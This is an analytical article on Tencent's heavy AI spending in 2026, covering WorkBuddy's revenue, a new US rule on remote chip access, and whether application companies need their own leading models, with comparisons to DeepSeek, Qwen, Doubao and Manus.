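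Cash from operations was low because Tencent had made large advance payments for computing power. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan, so the payments came to about 86 billion. Tencent said it needed the computing power to upgrade its models, run WorkBuddy, add AI to its other products and serve cloud customers.

The negative cash flow figure overstates what Tencent used up, since the company will receive computing power in return for the 86 billion. But the positive figure leaves out this payment, which Tencent has made and will lose money on if the computing power turns out to be worth less than it cost. Even the positive figure is less than a third of the previous year's free cash flow.

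Tencent ended September with 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash, whereas a year earlier it had 102.4 billion yuan more cash than debt. It sold bonds in June and again in October, some with terms as long as 30 years, according to *腾讯不佛了* (金玙璠, 2026). It also cut its share buybacks to about HK$7 billion in the quarter, compared with at least HK$80 billion in all of 2025.

Tencent holds 525.7 billion yuan in cash and deposits, plus listed investments worth 505.4 billion, so it is in no danger of running out of money. But shareholders didn't like the change. The shares had fallen about 40% that year by November 18, and they opened another 6.8% lower the morning after the results.

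### How much WorkBuddy earns

WorkBuddy is the best evidence that some of this money has bought something useful. Tencent launched it in March 2026, and by November it had more than 10 million daily users. Its third-quarter revenue was over five times its second-quarter revenue. On November 18, Lau told analysts that WorkBuddy's annualized gross revenue, based on the previous seven days, had passed $500 million, more than twice that of Tencent Meeting, the company's seven-year-old video-call service.

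At that rate, WorkBuddy would bring in about $125 million a quarter, or 0.9 billion yuan. The new AI products together lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, about 17 times as much. WorkBuddy's revenue is still small by comparison, but these figures can't be used to calculate its profit, because the loss covers several products and the models behind them and is already net of the products' third-quarter revenue.

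The $500 million is also an extrapolation from one week of WorkBuddy's revenue, about $9.6 million, which Tencent multiplied by 52. That week came just after the release of Hy4, and 卫夕指北 notes that a free offer on WorkBuddy ended during it, on November 15. If a normal week brings in $7 million, and customers spent an extra $2.6 million that week on tokens to use over the next few months, 52 normal weeks would bring in only $364 million. But if WorkBuddy keeps growing quickly, it will earn more than $500 million over the next year.

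The revenue figure is also gross, so it may include money that Tencent owes to other companies whose models run inside WorkBuddy. If a customer pays 100 yuan and Tencent owes 60 of it to a model developer, gross revenue is 100, but Tencent has only 40 to cover its own costs. Tencent hasn't disclosed the split.

WorkBuddy's users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, about 10 million per daily user. Tencent believes this makes WorkBuddy China's largest AI application. But token counts have the weakness Robin Li pointed out, and at least some of the use was free at the time.

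金玙璠 cites an outside estimate that generating this many tokens could cost more than 14 billion yuan a year, or about 0.38 yuan per million tokens. WorkBuddy's annualized revenue is 3.5 billion yuan, or less than 0.10 yuan per million tokens. If the estimate is right, revenue covers only about a quarter of the computing cost. With the free offer over, either revenue per token should rise or people will use the product less.

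Lau said that some users already spent up to 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. He had long been cautious about business software in China, where many companies use pirated copies, but they can't pirate a service that runs on Tencent's servers. Charging by use also lets Tencent earn more from the customers who get the most out of the service, as online games do when they sell virtual items.

### Martin Lau's case for the spending

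Analysts asked Lau on the call how Tencent would know whether its AI spending was worthwhile. He said the company should look at whether the money had created valuable products and businesses, according to 每日经济新闻. Usage would come first, then revenue, then profit. He couldn't say when the profit would come, and he thought such a business couldn't be planned like a building, whose owner can calculate the rent in advance.

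Yuanbao was Lau's main example of a product that had been less successful than expected. Tencent had sharply reduced its spending on the app and now wanted to make it more capable instead of adding users as fast as possible. This is a sensible lesson from the cash giveaway, which paid people to install a chatbot but gave them little reason to keep it.

Tencent is taking more care with Xiaowei, the WeChat assistant. It started testing Xiaowei in June, and the assistant now has 30 million daily users, about 2% of WeChat's monthly total. Xiaowei runs on a small, cheap model, and Lau said opening the assistant to all 1.4 billion users would still cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did early in the year. He admitted Xiaowei was weaker than Muse, Meta's assistant, but expected it to be as capable in a year to 18 months.

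He also suggested that Xiaowei could eventually add 10% or 20% to WeChat's revenue of several hundred billion yuan a year. If that revenue were 300 billion, the increase would be 30 to 60 billion. Tencent's new AI products lose about 61 billion yuan a year at the third-quarter rate, so even an extra 60 billion in revenue would roughly cover the losses only if nearly all of it were profit. Lau expected to have a much clearer idea within six to 12 months.

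Management also expects financial pressure to ease from 2028. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that the company had signed the long-term computing contracts it wanted, so advance payments would fall. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (郑, 2026) reports that payments for capital expenditure were already near their peak and would probably stay there through 2027 before declining. Lau added that Tencent could keep using the infrastructure it was building, that equipment should be much cheaper by 2028, and that the work each chip could do was multiplying every year.

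This forecast is plausible for cash but less certain for profit. If payments stay at 65 billion yuan a quarter through 2027, Tencent will have paid about 490 billion yuan over two years. Writing that off evenly over five years would mean a charge of about 24 billion yuan a quarter, twice Tencent's current depreciation of all property and equipment. Most of that charge would remain in 2028 and 2029, even if Tencent stopped buying.

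More efficient chips and software may not solve this problem. If the same server produces twice as many tokens next year but competition halves the price per token, Tencent earns the same revenue from it. The efficiency would help only if customers bought far more tokens or Tencent kept some of the savings. 凤凰网财经 points out that Tencent has given no upper limit for its spending and no date by which it expects to recover the money.

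### The new US computing rule

On November 15, three days before the results, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released a rule that made Tencent's plans harder to carry out. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries and use them remotely. The rule, which took effect on November 19, was meant to stop this.

The rule requires data centers outside China to have a US license if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies.

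卫夕指北 puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 closely related chips. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips abroad without a license for small experiments, but probably not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

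Lau said the rule would affect training and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result. Since April the company had released a new model or major update about every two months, and investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year. Tencent is withdrawing from some computing contracts it had paid for in advance, and it may get some of the money back.

Inference is less of a problem. Mitchell said that Chinese chips could run efficient models such as Hy4 flash well, and that Tencent had seen no damage to its cloud business. If that continues, the rule will slow the development of better models more than sales of existing ones. Lau expected all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips in the long run.

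### Lost patience or better products?

Tencent arguably gave up its patience in 2026. 金玙璠 calls the change a complete switch of strategy, and management's statements support this. Ma told staff in January that Tencent had been too slow and in November that it was late. The published notes included a warning that a company that waited might never get in.

The other reading is that Tencent kept its old strategy of entering markets late and catching up, and had reached the stage of that strategy that required spending. TMTPost reported that Zhu Xiaohu said at the end of 2025 that Tencent never pays for early experiments and acts only once a market is clear. By November 2026, Tencent had a strong model and a popular agent that needed far more computing power than the company had planned for a year earlier.

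The order of events favors the first reading, because Tencent committed much of the money before it had the results that management now uses to justify the spending. Capital expenditure had already risen to 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter, when WorkBuddy had only just appeared and Hy3 wasn't out. Tencent was already making unusually large advance payments in the second quarter, when WorkBuddy's revenue was less than a fifth of what it became in the third. It recorded the 81.4 billion before it released the finished Hy4. Lau said that until Hy3 and Hy4 came out, nobody could be sure that the money spent on training would produce a valuable model.

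WorkBuddy's rapid growth explains some of the later purchases, because Tencent needs chips to serve its users. The company has stayed fairly patient with its products. It cut spending on Yuanbao when the app disappointed, and it is testing Xiaowei on a small share of WeChat users before releasing it to everyone.

The chip shortage of 2025 explains a little more, since Tencent may have made some purchases in 2026 that it had wanted to make earlier. If Tencent had spent 13% of its revenue in 2025, the top of the range Lau had planned for, it would have spent 18.5 billion yuan more than it did. Its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was 106.6 billion yuan higher than a year before, so delayed purchases can account for at most about a sixth of the increase.

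The strongest evidence that Tencent changed its mind about timing is that it is buying equipment at prices it expects to fall. It is paying the higher prices because it believes waiting would do it more harm. If management still thought a delay made little difference, it could buy only what WorkBuddy needed and wait until 2028 for the rest.

Even so, Hy4 gives some support to Ma's original view that a company can start late and still catch up. Less than a year after Yao arrived, his team had taken Tencent from a model that needed rebuilding to one of the best in China. But because it started late, Tencent had to buy computing power when prices were high and American restrictions were getting tighter.

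## Whether an application company needs its own leading model

Tencent spent heavily in 2026 to build a leading model, yet WorkBuddy, its most successful new product, also runs on other developers' models. The case for putting applications first assumes that such models will be available to everyone, so that a company can win with its products alone. This was largely true in 2026 for ordinary office and consumer tasks, but the assumption is less safe for products that need the world's best model. A company that relies on other developers' models also depends on suppliers that may run short of computing power or start competing with it.

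The argument has three steps:

1. Several developers publish or cheaply sell models that are good enough for the product.
2. A company can switch from one model to another without much work.
3. Users choose a product because it is easy to reach and suits their needs, so small differences between models don't decide which product they use.

If only one developer sold a good enough model, it could raise its price at will. If switching models took a year, a company would be stuck with its first choice. And if users always moved to the most capable chatbot, a good design and a large existing audience would give a company little advantage.

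### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general capability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

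A company that relies on open models therefore faces a longer gap than the one on release day. Suppose the next leading open model comes out four months after Kimi K3.1 Pro and, like it, is 64 days behind at release. The gap would grow from 64 days to about 184 before the new model came out, and would average about four months. Epoch AI (2026) found the same average on its own index for the first months of 2026, and compared the capability gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

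The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A company choosing a model would do better to test it on its own customers' tasks.

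Whether a few months matter depends on the product. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, the best open one should succeed half the time on tasks of about seven hours.

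The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models always catching up. An application company that uses open models can accept this lag if its customers will wait a few months, as Pony Ma implied they will with his light bulb comparison. The lag makes no difference to an application that edits spreadsheets, but it could ruin one that is supposed to do a programmer's work for a whole day.

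### Prices and switching

Prices have fallen far enough to make the first step convincing for simple work. Tencent charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.281 per million output tokens for Hy4 flash, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026). At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about $0.00028. In May 2024, 01.AI's Yi-Large cost more than 30 times as much per input token.

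Open models' price advantage over closed ones is much smaller for the most capable open models. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on one index. But companies can choose among several suppliers. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's full Hy4 as the most intelligent open-weight models, followed by models from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

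Developers seem to move between models quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that lets them use many companies' models through one connection, customers used 15.8 trillion tokens a week on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in mid-September 2026, when the model was a few days old. Two months later they used 59.2 trillion a week, more than on any other model, according to *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (刘, 2026). Some of the growth was new work rather than switching, and people who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most about being able to switch. A company that changes the model behind a complicated agent has to check again that the new model follows its instructions and uses its tools correctly.

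WorkBuddy is stronger evidence because it is a large commercial product that uses many models. According to 卫夕指北, Martin Lau told analysts in November that WorkBuddy had become the biggest customer of almost all Chinese open-weight models. Tencent hasn't disclosed how much of the work is done by its own model, Hy4, so it is unclear how well WorkBuddy would do without it.

Another of Lau's answers on that call is less encouraging for companies that rely on cheap models. When an analyst asked whether Hy4 flash would reduce WorkBuddy's income per token, Lau said the cheap model was for winning customers and the strong ones were for making money from them. If he is right, the customers who pay most also care most about having a better model.

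### What users choose

The table compares China's main chatbots in September 2026, using data from the research firm QuestMobile. User numbers come from 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026), and frequency of use comes from 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

| Assistant | Company | Monthly users | Uses per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 419 million | 72.0 |
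| Qwen | Alibaba | 158 million | under 20 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 123 million | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | not available | 38.7 |
| Ernie | Baidu | not available | under 20 |

Multiplying the columns gives about 30 billion uses a month for Doubao, 8 billion for DeepSeek and at most 3 billion for Qwen. DeepSeek therefore gets at least two and a half times as many uses as Qwen, even though Qwen has more users.

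Yuanbao has offered DeepSeek's models since February 2025, but its users open it much less often than DeepSeek's users open DeepSeek's app. Access to a popular model evidently wasn't enough to get people to use Yuanbao as often. Doubao leads with models that ByteDance mostly keeps to itself, and Fortune (2026) credits its success to product design. Both cases fit with users choosing a chatbot for more than its model. But all five chatbots come from companies that train their own models, so the table can't show how a company without one would do.

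Differences in promotion also make the numbers hard to compare. Around the Chinese New Year in February 2026, Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan subsidizing orders placed through Qwen, such as bubble tea. The app's daily users rose from under 10 million to 30 million, then fell to 22 million within days, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU*. Tencent's cash giveaway raised Yuanbao's daily users from 20 million to 50 million, but the number then fell more sharply than Qwen's. These promotions explain the jumps better than any change in the models.

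Ernie's users are hard to count. A report cited by KrASIA (2026) gave it more than 200 million monthly users in January, but people can open it with a button inside the Baidu app, and someone who taps that button once a month counts as much as someone who uses Doubao all day. QuestMobile counts assistants inside other apps separately from standalone AI apps, so its total for Ernie could differ greatly from Baidu's.

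### Access and capacity

Chinese companies have fewer models to choose from than American ones because both China and American AI companies restrict access. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies in September 2025. This does little harm to an application company selling inside China, because its competitors there can't use the American models either. It matters more to a company that sells abroad, where rival products may run on Claude or GPT.

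It also means that a Chinese company's possible suppliers share many of the same risks. The developers of the four leading open-weight models are all Chinese, and the US rule of November 2026 makes it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad for training. 卫夕指北 expects Chinese models as a group to struggle. If all four fall behind together, switching among them won't help much. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier in December.

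Even a model that anyone can download needs chips to run on. In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek began limiting its free chat service because it was short of computing power. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) reports that some people could no longer resume long conversations after a week and that prompts were limited to around 40,000 Chinese characters. Some users ran out of their daily allowance in less than two hours, and DeepSeek offered no paid plan with a larger one.

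Long conversations use a lot of memory because a model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text to avoid recalculating them for each new token. 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) explains that idle conversations can take up scarce memory this way. Cutting them off frees memory for active users.

These limits didn't apply to companies that pay for DeepSeek's models through its API. But an outage on October 15 lasted more than four hours and affected both the API and the chatbot. An application that depended entirely on that API would have stopped working.

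Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a company can protect itself by running the model on its own servers or on servers rented from a cloud provider. But the obvious providers include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which sell competing applications, and chips are scarce for everyone. Tencent has plenty of servers and has reportedly bought a stake in DeepSeek, its supplier, but few application companies could acquire either. According to 刘, Tencent joined DeepSeek's October funding round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan.

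### What a company gains from its own model

The main argument for owning a model is that a company can design it for its product. Tencent offers Hy4 flash as an example. In Tencent's own test of office work, Hy4 flash cost an eighth as much per task as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 flash，单任务成本降至Hy4二十分之一*. In a blind test, also run by Tencent, 85 WorkBuddy users rated the results of 259 tasks. They liked Hy4 flash about as much as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and it was the fastest and cheapest of the models tested.

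Tencent chose the tasks, so other companies might see smaller savings. It also sells Hy4 flash through its cloud and plans to publish the weights. A company with a rival office agent could then get most of the same benefit without paying to train a model.

A company's savings also depend on its size. At WorkBuddy's volume of more than 100 trillion tokens a day, saving 0.1 yuan per million tokens would be worth 10 million yuan a day, or about 3.7 billion yuan a year, which could pay for a serious research team. A smaller company using 10 billion tokens a day would save about 365,000 yuan a year, which might not pay for one good researcher.

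Owning the model may also help a company learn from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. An application company can do something similar with open weights, since it also sees which answers its users reject. But it may have to repeat this training whenever a better base model comes out, which is why Baidu stopped its business units from tuning their own models.

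For most companies, then, the savings don't justify training a leading model. They may justify it for Tencent, because it has enormous volume and can use the same model in games, advertising and cloud services.

### When better models replace applications

At Baidu's developer conference in April 2025, Robin Li called better models a double-edged sword because they make new applications possible but can also make existing ones redundant, according to TechNode (2025). For example, an application that only summarizes long documents is hard to sell once every chatbot accepts files.

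On November 13, 2026, DeepSeek opened its app's web search, file reading and voice functions to outside developers. 南方都市报 notes that they can now build an almost exact copy of the DeepSeek app by turning on a few settings. This makes it easier to start an application company, but a company whose product consisted of those functions now has many more potential competitors.

Li advised developers to find the right use, pick the right model and learn a little about fine-tuning. This is sensible, but companies that build models can follow it too. An application company probably needs a use that draws on something those companies lack, such as a customer's records or the trust of a group of hospitals.

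At the same conference, Baidu launched Xinxiang, an agent app much like Manus, which a startup had released the month before. A year later, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were all supplying models to other businesses while selling their own office agents. In September 2026, WorkBuddy had 32.4 million monthly users, Baidu's office agent had 9.8 million and Qwen's had 7.9 million, according to 杨.

A supplier that becomes a competitor can reduce its customer's profit. Suppose an agent company charges $2 for a task and pays a model developer $1 for the tokens. If the developer starts selling the same service for $1.50, it collects 50 cents more per task. The agent company has to match that price and keeps only 50 cents instead of $1. But if it can switch to an open-weight model that costs 30 cents per task, it keeps $1.20 even at the lower price. The argument for relying on others' models is therefore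 much stronger when good open-weight ones exist.

Companies that put applications first depend partly on DeepSeek, which refuses to do the same. It is a safer supplier than most because it has shown little interest in its customers' markets. 刘 reports that Liang Wenfeng, who is still set on AGI, compared some of today's business opportunities to sesame seeds when he spoke to investors in July 2026.

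### Manus

Manus shows how much a company can build with other developers' models. Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, released Manus in March 2025 as an agent that carries out whole tasks, such as researching a subject and building a website about it. Co-founder Ji Yichao said that month that Manus used Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The company mainly contributed the software that let these models plan their work and use a browser and other tools.

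In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, and in December it said its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Meta announced at the end of that month that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion, or about 20 times that revenue. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal. Even if the authorities undo the sale, the price shows that a company without a foundation model can build something very valuable in less than a year.

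The $100 million overstates what Manus could keep, since it had to pay for the models. If 60% of its revenue went to the models' developers, it would have had $40 million left for salaries, servers and other expenses. Manus also relied on a model that Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so a startup that wanted to serve Chinese customers could not have copied its approach exactly. WorkBuddy, which arrived a year later and had Tencent's existing customers to sell to, reached about five times as much annualized revenue within eight months.

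Meta already had its own models and billions of users but still chose to buy an agent that ran on other companies' models.
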